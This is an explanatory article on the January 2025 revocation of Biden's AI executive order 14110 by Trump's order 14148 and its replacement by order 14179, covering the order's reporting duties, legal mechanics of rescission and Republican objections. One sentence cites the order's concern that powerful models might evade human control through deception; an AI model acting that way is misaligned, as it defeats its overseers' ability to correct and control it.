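# The January 2025 revocation of Executive Order 14110 and its replacement, Executive Order 14179

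## The 2023 order and what revoking it could undo

On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, President Joe Biden's October 2023 order on artificial intelligence (AI). Three days later Trump signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, which called for a review of everything federal agencies had done under the old order and for a new action plan on AI. In almost fifteen months under Biden's order, agencies had written rules for their own use of AI, published guidance for employers and landlords, proposed a regulation and signed testing agreements with AI companies. Revoking the order did not itself undo this work, and undoing it went differently for each kind of document.

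An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. Neither the Constitution nor any statute defines the term, as Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, a primer for the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress. An order has the force of law only if it draws on a power the president already holds, either under Article II of the Constitution or because Congress delegated it. It stays in effect, even after the president who signed it leaves office, until a court strikes it down, a president changes or revokes it, or, if it relies on a power Congress delegated, Congress overrides it.

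### What Biden ordered

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. It takes up 36 pages of the Federal Register, the government's official journal (*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). The order states eight principles, then mostly lists tasks, many with a named official, a deadline and a required product.

Section 4.2 affected private companies most directly. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president collect information from industry for national defense. Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order used this term for a large general-purpose AI model that could pose serious security risks, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or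 evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if the version released to the public had safeguards.

Companies had to tell the government their training plans, how they protected the training process, who held the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs), and how they secured those weights. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, which is structured testing that tries to make an AI system fail or do harm in order to find its flaws. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters themselves. Section 4.2 did not require companies to get the government's permission before releasing a model. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that also runs export controls, later proposed a regulation requiring quarterly reports for training runs above 10²⁶ operations and for the largest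 clusters.

The order gave most of the work on testing and standards to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for developing AI safely, including procedures for red-teaming and a supplement on generative AI to its existing AI Risk Management Framework. The guidelines were meant to promote consensus industry standards, so most of them were voluntary. But once NIST had finished its red-teaming guidance, the test results that companies were required to report had to follow it. The Energy Department was to build tools for checking whether AI models could produce nuclear, chemical or biological threats.

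Biden's order called for a good deal of guidance on AI and civil rights. The housing department was to issue guidance on tenant-screening software that might violate the Fair Housing Act. The Labor Department was to advise federal contractors on avoiding discrimination when they hire with AI, and the Agriculture and Health departments were to address automated systems in public benefits. For workers, the Labor Department had 180 days to publish principles and best practices for employers. It also had to make clear that employers who monitor staff with AI must still pay them for all hours worked. Much of this applied existing law to new tools without creating new law.

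The order made the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office whose memoranda bind federal agencies, responsible for the government's own use of AI. OMB was to require each agency to appoint a chief AI officer and follow minimum safeguards wherever its AI affected people's rights or safety. The practices Biden listed included testing for discriminatory effects, telling people that an agency was using AI, and letting them appeal to a human. The order also covered less disputed subjects, such as visas for AI specialists, patents, and computing power for academic researchers.

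The order's definition of "agency" left out independent regulators, so Biden could only encourage bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission to act. The order also gave no one a right to enforce it in court. Companies and citizens therefore could not sue over missed deadlines in 2024, and the 2025 revocation did not take away any right to sue.

### How much agencies had done by January 2025

Agencies had carried out much of Executive Order 14110 before it was revoked, though the exact share depends on the count used. The Biden White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), a fact sheet for the order's first anniversary, reported that agencies had completed every action due in the first year, more than one hundred in all, on time. Researchers at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), who kept a line-by-line tracker, counted 150 requirements in the whole order. If the two counts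 used the same units, which is not certain, agencies had finished about two-thirds of the order by October 2024.

Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* could confirm only 11 of the 21 requirements that the White House had declared complete at the 90-day mark, and 49 of 69 at 180 days. The tracker relied on public information, so the gap may reflect poor publishing as much as unfinished work. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025), published three days before the revocation, looked more closely at a few of the requirements on federal agencies. It found that agencies had taken significant steps on AI leadership but that the effort still needed senior officials to coordinate it.

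The order had produced some concrete results. According to the White House, companies had told the Commerce Department about their red-team tests, training plans and computing clusters. The US AI Safety Institute, a new testing body at the department, had begun examining major models before release under agreements with two leading developers. Agencies had hired more than 250 AI practitioners. A pilot program had given over 150 research teams access to computing power and other AI resources.

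A new president could prevent less of the order's work than the campaign promises of repeal suggested. According to Axios' *AI executive order hits 1 year mark* (2024), agencies would carry out most of the order before the next administration arrived. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Axios that it would make no sense for whoever won the election to throw the work away and start again.

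Some of the order's tasks were still unfinished. BIS had proposed its reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finalized it. The National Science Foundation had until April 2025 to establish at least four new AI research institutes, and by the order's first anniversary the White House could cite two. The order also set continuing duties with no end date, such as yearly assessments of AI risks to critical infrastructure and periodic updates to OMB's guidance.

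### What revocation ends

A president can normally revoke a predecessor's executive order at once, for any reason and without consulting Congress or the courts, unless Congress has written the order's terms into statute. Presidents often do this. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) gives the example of notices telling federal contractors' employees that they need not join a union. George H. W. Bush ordered the notices in 1992, Bill Clinton cancelled them in 1993, George W. Bush brought them back in 2001 and Barack Obama cancelled them again in 2009.

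Trump used the same power on 20 January 2025, when Executive Order 14148 revoked the 2023 order along with other Biden-era actions (Federal Register, 2025). Officials no longer had to meet its outstanding deadlines, and its continuing duties lapsed unless something other than the order supported them.

Some of what the 2023 order covered depended on the order alone, and some had a separate basis in statute. Biden created the White House AI Council, a committee of senior officials, in the order itself, so revoking the order removed the council's legal basis. He told the homeland security secretary to set up the AI Safety and Security Board under the Homeland Security Act of 2002. Revocation did not affect that act, so the board's future was up to the secretary. Agencies' yearly inventories of their AI uses also rest on a statute, the Advancing American AI Act, so they do not depend on a president's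 order.

Most of what the order produced survives its revocation. Once an official signs a memorandum or publishes guidance, it is the agency's own act and remains in effect until someone with authority over it withdraws it. Presidents draft their orders with this in mind. When Obama revoked two of George W. Bush's orders on rulemaking in 2009, he separately instructed agencies to rescind the rules, guidelines and policies that had implemented them, as Richards describes. Trump's replacement order did the same. Its text, reprinted in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, required agencies to "suspend, revise, or rescind" conflicting actions taken under the 2023 order and gave OMB 60 days to revise two named memoranda. These instructions would have been unnecessary if the revocation on 20 January had already ended those actions and memoranda.

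Revoking an order can still weaken a document that the revocation does not withdraw. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), the proposed BIS rule, cites the Defense Production Act, an older executive order on defense resources and the 2023 order as its legal authority. Trump revoked only the 2023 order, which removed the presidential command to use the power Congress had granted. The power itself remained, and a later president could in principle use it to demand the same reports.

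### How each kind of document comes to an end

A final rule, meaning a regulation that an agency has completed and published, is the hardest thing for a new administration to remove. The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that governs how agencies make rules, counts repealing a rule as rulemaking, so the agency must usually publish a proposal, take and consider public comments, and publish a new final rule, which in most cases cannot take effect for at least 30 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions* (2024) describes these steps and a faster route for recent rules. Under the Congressional Review Act, Congress can cancel a recent rule by passing a fast-track resolution that the president signs. Presidents do not generally rewrite regulations by executive order. When Trump did so in 2018 to change how the government hires administrative law judges,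 the Congressional Research Service's *Can a President Amend Regulations by Executive Order?* (2018) called the method somewhat unusual.

A proposed rule is much easier to stop because it doesn't bind anyone yet. New presidents commonly freeze all unfinished rules in their first days, and Trump did this on the same day he revoked the 2023 order, according to Brookings' *What will deregulation look like under the second Trump administration*. A freeze halts work on a proposal, but the proposal stays on the public record until the agency formally withdraws it, and the agency may leave it there.

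Guidance is a nonbinding document in which an agency explains how it interprets or will apply the law. Unless a statute requires more, the agency can rescind guidance without public comment, and a new president can order the agency to do so on the first day. OMB memoranda are about as easy to replace, even though they bind agencies. OMB issued two new memoranda after the revocation, and FedScoop's *Trump White House releases guidance for AI use, acquisition in government* found that much in them looked similar to the previous two.

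None of these procedures applies to the testing agreements with AI developers. Either the government or the company might want to leave an agreement, and the agreement's terms determine how each can do so.

| Kind of document | Example from the 2023 order | Who can end it | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMB memorandum | M-24-10, on agencies' use of AI | OMB, on its own or on the president's instruction | A new memorandum that rescinds or replaces it; no public comment needed |
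| Proposed rule | The BIS reporting rule of September 2024 | The Commerce Department; the president can freeze work on it | Withdrawal, or leaving it unfinished |
| Final rule | Health Department rule on transparency for AI in certified health software, which the White House counted among the order's results | The Health Department, or Congress | New rulemaking with public comment, or an act of Congress; a fast-track resolution for recent rules |
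| Guidance | The Labor Department's AI principles and best practices for employers | The agency that issued it, on its own or on the president's instruction | Withdrawal by the agency, usually without public comment |
| Signed agreement | The AI Safety Institute's testing agreements with two developers | The government or the company | Whatever the agreement provides |

Besides these formal routes, an administration has informal ones. It can weaken a rule that is still legally in force by cutting the budget or staff for enforcing it, or leave a document on a website while officials stop acting on it. Brookings's account of deregulation covers only the formal mechanisms, not cuts to enforcement. A document's legal status in 2025 is therefore only part of the evidence about whether it still had any effect.

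Conversely, an agency can withdraw a document while the legal obligation behind it remains. The housing department's guidance on tenant screening explained how the Fair Housing Act applies to software that ranks applicants. If the department took the guidance down, a landlord who uses such software would have the same duty under the act, but less official advice on how to meet it.

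## Why the Republican campaign promised repeal

By December 2023, about a month after Biden signed the order, Trump was promising to revoke it, and the Republican Party put the promise in its platform in July 2024. Republicans and their allies argued that Biden had misused the Defense Production Act and that the order's reporting duties would grow into a licensing system that protected large companies. They also argued that its civil-rights provisions imposed left-wing politics on AI, and that regulation would make the United States lose its lead over China. Apart from the Defense Production Act objection, which concerned the order as written, these arguments were mostly about what agencies might do next, though some had a basis in the text.

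### From an Iowa rally to the party platform

Conservative groups objected to the order before Trump did. The day after the White House announced it, David Dunmoyer of the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a think tank, warned that it would "set the stage for a new government agency". Two weeks later, the free-market advocacy group Americans for Prosperity announced requests for government records on why Biden had used emergency powers for AI (*AFP Foundation Launches FOIA Investigation of Biden Overreach on AI*, 2023).

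Trump made his pledge at a December rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI*. He promised that on his first day he would revoke Biden's order and prohibit anyone from using AI to censor Americans. He had just claimed that Alejandro Mayorkas, Biden's homeland security secretary, had used AI to censor political speech. At this stage Trump gave free speech as his reason, not the cost to companies or competition with China.

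Other Republicans made more detailed arguments against the order in 2024. In February, twenty state attorneys general, led by Sean Reyes of Utah, told Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo in a letter that the order lacked legal authority. On 21 March, Representative Nancy Mace of South Carolina chaired a House subcommittee hearing on the order. The House Oversight Committee published the transcript as *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, attacked the order in a letter and two committee statements in July.

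The platform of the Republican Party (2024), dated 8 July, has two sentences on AI. The party promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation", and accused the order of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology". In its place, the party would support "AI Development rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The plank is in the chapter on the economy, between cryptocurrency and space. It does not mention the Defense Production Act, licensing or China, and AI is not among the twenty numbered promises that open the platform. Adam Thierer, a technology analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, called the plank an "unsurprising backlash" to Biden's attempt to make AI policy alone, in a comment reprinted in the institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*.

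Some of Trump's allies were already drafting a replacement. The Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch ‘Manhattan Projects’ for Defense* (2024) described a plan for a series of large military AI projects and an immediate review of "unnecessary and burdensome regulations". Business Insider linked the draft to Larry Kudlow, Trump's former chief economic adviser, and the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank. The draft also included "industry-led" agencies that would study AI models and protect them from foreign powers, so these allies still saw a role for government in examining advanced models, but wanted industry to lead the work.

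The Post noted that the plan would favor Silicon Valley investors, who were then moving to support Trump. Fortune (2024) reported that Trump's running mate, JD Vance, also had ties to Silicon Valley figures who wanted less AI regulation.

Trump's White House later presented the revocation as a promise kept. In its fact sheet for the replacement order, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), it repeated the platform's charge that Biden's order was dangerous and hindered innovation, and objected to "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI".

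### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Critics made their most detailed case against the reporting requirement in section 4.2, which relied on the Defense Production Act. Congress passed the act during the Korean War to let the president ensure that industry produced what national defense required. At the March hearing, Mace asked what the reports had to do with defense production. She argued that the country was not at war and that Biden's new powers had no natural end date because AI was not going away. She called this use of the act "quite frankly, illegal". She was milder in her prepared remarks (House Oversight Committee, *Mace Opens Second Hearing on White House Overreach on AI*, 2024), where she left the legal conclusion to the attorneys general.

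Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, made the argument to the subcommittee in more detail. He said the act deals with threats to industry's ability to supply what the country needs for defense, and American companies had no difficulty supplying AI. Even if they had, he argued, section 4.2 would not have increased production and would only have made companies prepare sensitive documents for the government. He added that Congress was considering 28 AI bills and that the president could not use the act to preempt it. The attorneys general made a similar case. According to the Utah Attorney General, they accepted that a president could use the act to order materials for military defense, but not to supervise how a technology develops.

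The act's wording helps Biden more than these accounts suggest. Section 705 lets the president require reports that are "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the act, and collect information to study whether American industry can support national defense. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, conceded that this language was broad. She argued that the president's discretion extends only to the act's purposes, and that courts would want a direct connection between the reports and national defense. A court might also apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to find that Congress delegated a decision of great economic or political significance unless it clearly said so.

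Mehra found no such connection because she read section 4.2 as a response to general social harms such as bias and disinformation. Those words come from the order's opening statement of purpose, while section 4.2 covered models that could pose a serious risk to national security, economic security, or public health or safety. The act uses nearly the same terms to define critical infrastructure, and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 Congress added protection of critical infrastructure to the act's definition of national defense. The link to defense was therefore closer than Mehra thought, although a court could still have found it too speculative.

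Biden's defenders could also point to precedent. Representative Tim Burchett of Tennessee asked at the hearing whether the government had ever used the act to extract information from companies rather than to encourage production. Neither Thierer nor Chilson could think of an earlier case. But the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security conducts industry surveys that companies must answer, relying on section 705 and a regulation older than Biden's order. The precedent is inexact, because a survey of an industry's capacity differs from a continuing duty to report training plans and safety tests. No court decided the matter before Trump revoked the order.

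At the hearing, the order's defenders relied more on political arguments than on the statute. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, the Democrats' witness, said Biden had invoked the act because Congress had not legislated. Representative Gerald Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, pointed out that none of the 28 bills had become law. Congress's inaction may explain why Biden acted, but it does not give a president legal authority.

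Few of the critics wanted presidents to stop using the act altogether. Mehra thought courts would probably defer to Trump if he required AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. She also criticized both presidents' earlier uses of the act, including Trump's order to keep meat-processing plants open during the pandemic and Biden's to speed up baby formula production. Trump has continued to use the act in his second term, for minerals in 2025 and for energy projects in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

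### Reporting, licensing and large companies

Section 4.2 created a reporting duty but no license, though critics often described the duty as if companies needed permission to build AI. The attorneys general wrote that the order gave the Commerce Department a "gatekeeping function", in a passage that Fox News quoted. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told the March hearing that the order signaled a "seek permission first approach".

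Some claims at the hearing overstated what companies had to hand over. Huddleston spoke of "government-run red teaming", but section 4.2 required companies to report the results of their own tests. Mace said firms would have to share their most valuable secrets "on a daily basis". The order required reports "on an ongoing basis", and BIS later proposed making them quarterly. Companies did not have to hand over their models' weights.

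The order's reporting requirement initially covered most models only if their training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Chilson told the subcommittee that, as he understood it, no existing model had passed that threshold. He had still heard that the Commerce Department sent requests to some companies in mid-December 2023, and he suggested this might be because the order also required reports from companies that intended to develop such a model.

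The critics had better grounds for complaining about uncertainty. Representative William Timmons of South Carolina asked whether executives or board members could go to jail if their company failed to report. Turner Lee agreed that the government needed to clarify enforcement, and Thierer said the attorneys general had asked the Commerce Department similar questions and got no answers. Chilson worried that companies would keep their models just below the threshold or move abroad. Both responses were plausible, but the witnesses did not point to a company that had done either. Mehra expected compliance to be expensive but acknowledged that specific cost figures were not readily available.

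Chilson also objected that the order defined AI so broadly that agencies might regulate ordinary software, even formulas in complicated spreadsheets. Biden had taken the definition from a statute that Congress passed in 2020, and Trump used the same one in Executive Order 14179. Section 4.2 applied only to the most powerful models and the largest computing clusters. The worry was fair for the many guidance documents that agencies had yet to write, but it was about how agencies would use the definition rather than its wording.

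Cruz's main concern was that regulation would protect big companies from competition. In a letter to Raimondo dated 1 July 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), he wrote that the order would "preemptively chill AI innovation and protect powerful and established AI companies". In a statement later that month, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, he described what economists call regulatory capture, arguing that wealthy AI entrepreneurs exaggerate the dangers of their products, place former employees in government to write the rules, and then applaud rules that their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

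In his letter, Cruz gave some evidence of close ties between government and the AI industry. He noted that Paul Christiano, a senior official at the US AI Safety Institute, had previously led a research team at OpenAI, and that outside donors were paying the salaries of some AI fellows in federal agencies. But section 4.2 is a poor example of rules that burden small firms. Its reporting requirements applied to the companies with the largest models and computing clusters, so most startups had nothing to report. The order also directed agencies to promote competition in AI.

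Cruz's argument depended more on what might happen later, if agencies lowered the threshold or if voluntary guidance became compulsory in practice. Representative Eric Burlison of Missouri, who had worked in healthcare software for twenty years, drew a comparison with electronic medical records, where he said federal requirements had driven many small suppliers out of business and left the market close to a duopoly. But those requirements determined whether doctors received full Medicare payments, and the order had nothing similar for AI.

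Fear of licensing continued after the order was revoked. In May 2026 David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told the president that a plan for voluntary government testing of new models would amount to licensing in practice, according to a Politico story that Fortune (2026) summarized. Sacks also worried that a later administration could make the tests mandatory. The objection could therefore apply even to a voluntary plan from a Republican White House.

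### Free speech and "Radical Leftwing ideas"

The platform's charge of ideology combined the complaint that the government might use AI policy to censor speech with the complaint that rules against discrimination would push AI systems toward progressive views. Cruz treated the two as one in his opening statement at a July 2024 hearing (the Senate Commerce Committee's *Attempts to Regulate the Totality of the Internet Will Hurt US Prosperity*), where he said official talk of stopping "bias", "misinformation" or "discrimination" in AI was "code for 'speech police.'" The attorneys general suspected that the reporting requirements were "merely a pretext" for finding out who was building AI models and pressing them to change those models to suit the administration.

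These critics could point to the order's text. Its opening statement listed disinformation among the harms that irresponsible use of AI could worsen, and its definition of red-teaming mentioned tests for "harmful or discriminatory outputs". NIST was to write guidance for such tests, and companies would report results based on it. An administration that wanted to influence what chatbots say about politics could have used the reports to see how each company handled the subject. At the March hearing, Mace asked whether developers should have to give the government all their test results, even on politics or religion. Turner Lee answered yes, "especially in high stakes".

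However, Executive Order 14110 did not tell any agency to block, remove or correct political speech, and section 4.2 did not let officials demand changes to a model because of its test results. Until NIST finished its guidance, the tests that companies had to report concerned dangers such as biological weapons and software vulnerabilities. The attorneys general were objecting to how the reports might be misused. Trump's Iowa pledge had even less to do with the order's contents, because he was complaining about something he said the homeland security secretary had already done.

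The two sides disagreed about what the order contained on discrimination. Most of its civil-rights provisions applied existing law to new software. Turner Lee told the hearing that people often cannot learn which factors an algorithm used in a credit or housing decision, so they may lose opportunities without knowing why. She praised Biden for openly including words such as "equity", and the critics objected to that language. Cruz quoted the order's call for "rigorous regulation", a phrase from its statement of principles on equity and civil rights. He was right that Biden wanted more oversight, though the phrase did not impose a duty on any company.

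### The race with China

At the March hearing, Mace and Thierer both warned that regulating AI could help China. Mace said the biggest national security concern about AI was losing the American lead. Thierer said the order did not bind developers in China, or in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which were also investing heavily. He credited light regulation for American success on the internet and said 18 of the world's 25 largest digital technology companies were based in the United States. Cruz similarly compared the American and European economies since 1993.

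These comparisons cover decades of policy on taxes, investment, privacy and much else, so they are weak evidence about the effect of a reporting duty on a few AI developers. Huddleston acknowledged that many other factors contributed to Europe's weaker record. Turner Lee thought the order would help the United States compete, because companies would have clearer expectations and the government would invest in research and skilled workers. She argued that the country had stood back during the development of 5G mobile networks and then had to catch up with China. Neither side offered evidence of how the order had affected AI development in its first five months.

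Critics argued more specifically that the reports themselves were a security risk. Mace cited a warning by John Villasenor of Brookings that the government would be compiling a "target list" for foreign hackers, and noted that hackers had broken into Raimondo's email account the year before. This objection did apply to the order as written, since it required companies to send sensitive information to a department that had recently been breached. But section 4.2 also required companies to report how they protected their model weights, which could have shown the government where foreign spies might steal them.

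### What some critics wanted to keep

Several of the order's critics supported parts of it. At the hearing on "overreach", Mace said she was glad that the order strengthened the government's own AI workforce and made it easier for agencies to buy AI from private companies. The House Oversight Committee's *Mace Opens Hearing on White House Policy on AI* (2023) shows that she had stressed the need to recruit AI experts at an earlier hearing. Connolly reminded her that a witness chosen by Republicans for an earlier hearing had called the order and OMB's accompanying memorandum "important steps".

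Chilson thought some of the order's work would be "productive and appropriate", particularly the work on the government's own use of AI. Thierer found some provisions "more reasonable" than the ones he attacked, and Dunmoyer called many of the order's principles and goals "laudable". The provisions on federal use had a Republican precedent, since Trump had signed an order in 2020 setting principles for agencies' use of AI.

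The Republican platform promised to repeal the whole order. Even so, Mehra wrote in January 2025 that it was unclear whether Trump would repeal all or only part of it. She recommended that he modify it to focus on national defense.

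## The first-day rescission, Executive Order 14148

Trump revoked the 2023 order on AI within hours of returning to the White House on 20 January 2025. He did so in Executive Order 14148, which revoked 78 of Biden's actions and gave no reason related to AI. It was one of 26 executive orders he issued that day, according to Ballotpedia's *Declaring a National Energy Emergency* (2025).

### Item (ggg)

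Trump titled the order "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions". Section 2, as printed in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), lists 67 executive orders and 11 presidential memoranda, lettered (a) to (zzz). The AI order is item (ggg), the 59th. The list is in date order, so the AI order comes between a 2023 order about COVID-19 vaccination of federal workers and a 2024 order imposing sanctions over violence in the West Bank. Its entry consists of its number, date and title.

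In section 1, Trump justified the order by saying that Biden's administration had filled the government with "deeply unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices". He said diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs had replaced merit with a "preferential hierarchy", and he blamed "climate extremism" for inflation and for overburdening businesses with regulation. He also objected to orders "to open the borders". He used none of the arguments Republicans had made about AI during the campaign, including those about the Defense Production Act, licensing and competition with China. The government's subject index for the order has entries for climate change and DEI but none for AI.

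The passage on DEI comes closest to the party platform's complaint about "Radical Leftwing ideas", because Biden's AI order had a section on equity and civil rights. Trump did not make that connection and had no duty to give reasons. But officials who had spent a year carrying out the AI order could not tell from Executive Order 14148 which parts of their work he objected to.

### The reviews in section 3

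Section 3 dealt with what agencies had already done under the 78 revoked actions. In section 3(a), Trump told agency heads to take immediate steps to end "unlawful and radical DEI ideology" in federal programs. He did not define the phrase. An official could have applied it to guidance on discrimination by AI systems, but could hardly have applied it to a report on biological weapons or a standard for testing software.

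Section 3(b) covered much more of the AI work. It required the directors of the White House's Domestic Policy Council and National Economic Council to review all federal actions taken under any item on the list and then "take necessary steps to rescind, replace, or amend such actions as appropriate". The review included memoranda, guidance and proposed rules under the AI order, as well as all agency actions under the other 77 items, on subjects as different as voting access and offshore drilling.

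Trump set no deadline for this review and no test specific to AI. Section 4 left agencies' legal authority intact and required officials to carry out the order consistently with existing law. If only an agency could withdraw a document, the two directors therefore still needed that agency to do so through the legally required procedure.

The directors had 45 days to send Trump a list of further Biden-era orders, memoranda and proclamations to rescind, and a list of replacements.

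In section 3(c), Trump gave the National Security Advisor the same 45 days to recommend which of Biden's national security memoranda to rescind. Such memoranda are presidential directives on defense, intelligence and foreign policy. The advisor had to review every one issued during Biden's term for harm to "national security, domestic resilience, and American values".

One of Biden's national security memoranda was about AI. In section 4.8 of the 2023 AI order (Federal Register, 2023), he had told his staff to draft a memorandum on how the military and intelligence agencies should use AI and respond to adversaries' use of it, and he issued it in October 2024. Revoking the AI order did not revoke the memorandum, which was a separate presidential document and was not on the list of rescinded actions. It was subject to review under section 3(c) of Executive Order 14148 as a national security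 memorandum, and arguably under section 3(b) as well, since the AI order had called for it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* pointed out that the replacement order would also require officials to re-evaluate it.

Trump signed a second list on 14 March 2025, eight days after the 45-day deadline. The White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) cited the lists he had asked his advisers to compile and revoked 18 more Biden-era documents. Two were national security memoranda, on the foreign policy workforce and on arms transfers. Six concerned the Defense Production Act, including Biden's use of it for infant formula. The list did not include the AI memorandum or any other document devoted to AI. Because it contains only presidential documents, it does not show what the two directors did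 about agencies' work under the AI order. By then that work was also under a separate review, which Trump had ordered on 23 January.

### What stopped that day

The largest immediate change was that companies developing the most powerful models no longer had to give the government their safety test results and other information about those models. The Associated Press report *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies* (O'Brien and Parvini, 2025) described this duty as one major piece of Biden's order that had remained until Trump rescinded it. Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) also reported that the revocation halted the requirements immediately. The Commerce Department's reporting rule was still only a proposal, so it could not keep the duty in force.

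Agencies also seem to have stopped work that the revocation did not strictly require them to stop. Eric Gastfriend, executive director of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told the Associated Press that agencies had frozen work on AI policies begun under Biden as soon as Trump repealed the order. This is one advocate's account, but it is plausible, because officials knew a review was coming and had little reason to continue work the White House might soon cancel.

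The rescission left completed work in place. The Council on Foreign Relations concluded that the repeal itself "had little substantive impact", because agencies had essentially completed the order's tasks. That conclusion fits the reports and guidelines, which agencies could finish, better than it fits the companies' reporting duty, which had no end date.

The status of two OMB memoranda, M-24-10 on agencies' use of AI and M-24-18 on their purchases of it, was less clear. *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025), published by the law firm Wiley on 22 January, told clients that the fate of many efforts under the order was uncertain and advised them to watch for signs that OMB would revoke or update the memoranda. The next day, Trump ordered OMB to revise both.

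### Biden's AI documents that were not on the list

When Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, he left in place Biden's Executive Order 14141 on AI infrastructure, as Shepardson (2025) noted in the Reuters report *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks*. Biden had issued that order on 14 January 2025, six days before leaving office. It called for leasing federal sites owned by the Defense and Energy departments to companies building AI data centers.

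The omission of Biden's infrastructure order is a little surprising, because that order cited the 2023 order as a source of its priorities. It was not too recent to include, since the list has an item from 16 January. Trump did not explain the choice. The most likely reason is that he also wanted more data centers and did not object to the order's main purpose.

Trump revoked Biden's data center order six months later, on 23 July 2025, and this time he signed a replacement the same day, Executive Order 14318, on permits for data centers. The notes to the U.S. Code's *Definitions* reprint the new order. It kept the idea of offering federal land to developers but told agencies to speed up environmental reviews, whereas Biden's order had included measures to limit the data centers' effect on the environment.

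Biden's cybersecurity order of 16 January 2025, Executive Order 14144, survived the first-day rescission. One section set up research programs on using AI to defend computer networks and on designing secure AI systems. Trump amended the order in June 2025 but did not revoke it. The title of his amending order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Sustaining Select Efforts to Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025), indicates that he was keeping part of Biden's work.

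The first-day list also left out regulations, because it contained only presidential orders and memoranda. A week earlier, the Commerce Department had issued new restrictions on AI chip exports, which Nvidia and other companies criticized. Trump's revocation of the 2023 order did not affect those restrictions.

### The March 2025 letter to Congress

On 17 March 2025, Trump wrote to Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, that he had revoked the AI order. Congress printed the letter, with the rescission order attached, as the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Trump explained that the AI order had amended Executive Order 13694, in which President Obama declared a national emergency on 1 April 2015 over cyberattacks, and that this emergency "remains in effect".

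Trump reported the revocation to Congress because part of the AI order relied on emergency powers. The companies' duty to report on their own models came from the Defense Production Act, but other parts of section 4.2 used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 statute that lets a president control certain dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. On the day he signed the AI order, Biden told Congress in his *Letter to Congressional Leaders* (2023) that the order added record-keeping and reporting requirements about foreigners who use American cloud services. The requirements covered foreign customers who rented computing power to train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Biden authorized the Commerce Department to write regulations for this purpose, and breaking a regulation under the 1977 act can bring penalties including up to 20 years in prison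 for willful violations.

The 1977 act, in *Title 50* of the U.S. Code, requires a president to report to Congress immediately after using these powers, as Biden did in his letter. Trump ended that use of the powers when he revoked the AI order. The title page of his printed letter cites the same reporting provision, along with the National Emergencies Act. The provision applies to a president who uses the powers and does not mention one who stops using them, so it is less clear that it required Trump to write. The letter was routine, however. The Congressional Record (2025) for 18 March has similar notices about other orders, including one about Trump's 20 January change to an older order.

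Revoking an order can sometimes end a national emergency, so Trump stated that the cyber emergency continued. In a companion letter of the same date, the White House told Congress that the rescission order had ended the national emergency over the West Bank, which one of the revoked orders had declared. The AI order had relied on the cyber emergency declared in 2015, so revoking it removed the extra requirements for cloud companies without ending that emergency. The government could still freeze the property of people behind major cyberattacks, and a president could still use the emergency to demand information about foreign cloud customers.

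A national emergency lapses on its anniversary unless the president renews it. Trump renewed this one in a notice dated 27 March 2025 (White House, 2025). He renewed it again a year later and informed Congress in *Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (Trump, 2026). These documents describe the AI order as having taken "additional steps" under the emergency, which matches Biden's wording in 2023 and is more precise than "amended".

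### Which order did the revoking

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148, which he signed on Monday, 20 January 2025. Many accounts credit the revocation to the replacement, Executive Order 14179, but he signed that order in the Oval Office three days later, on Thursday. On Tuesday, Frazier (2025), in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, wrote for the legal site Lawfare that Trump had yet to announce a new order on AI. According to O'Brien and Parvini, it was not clear until Thursday whether he planned to replace Biden's order at all.

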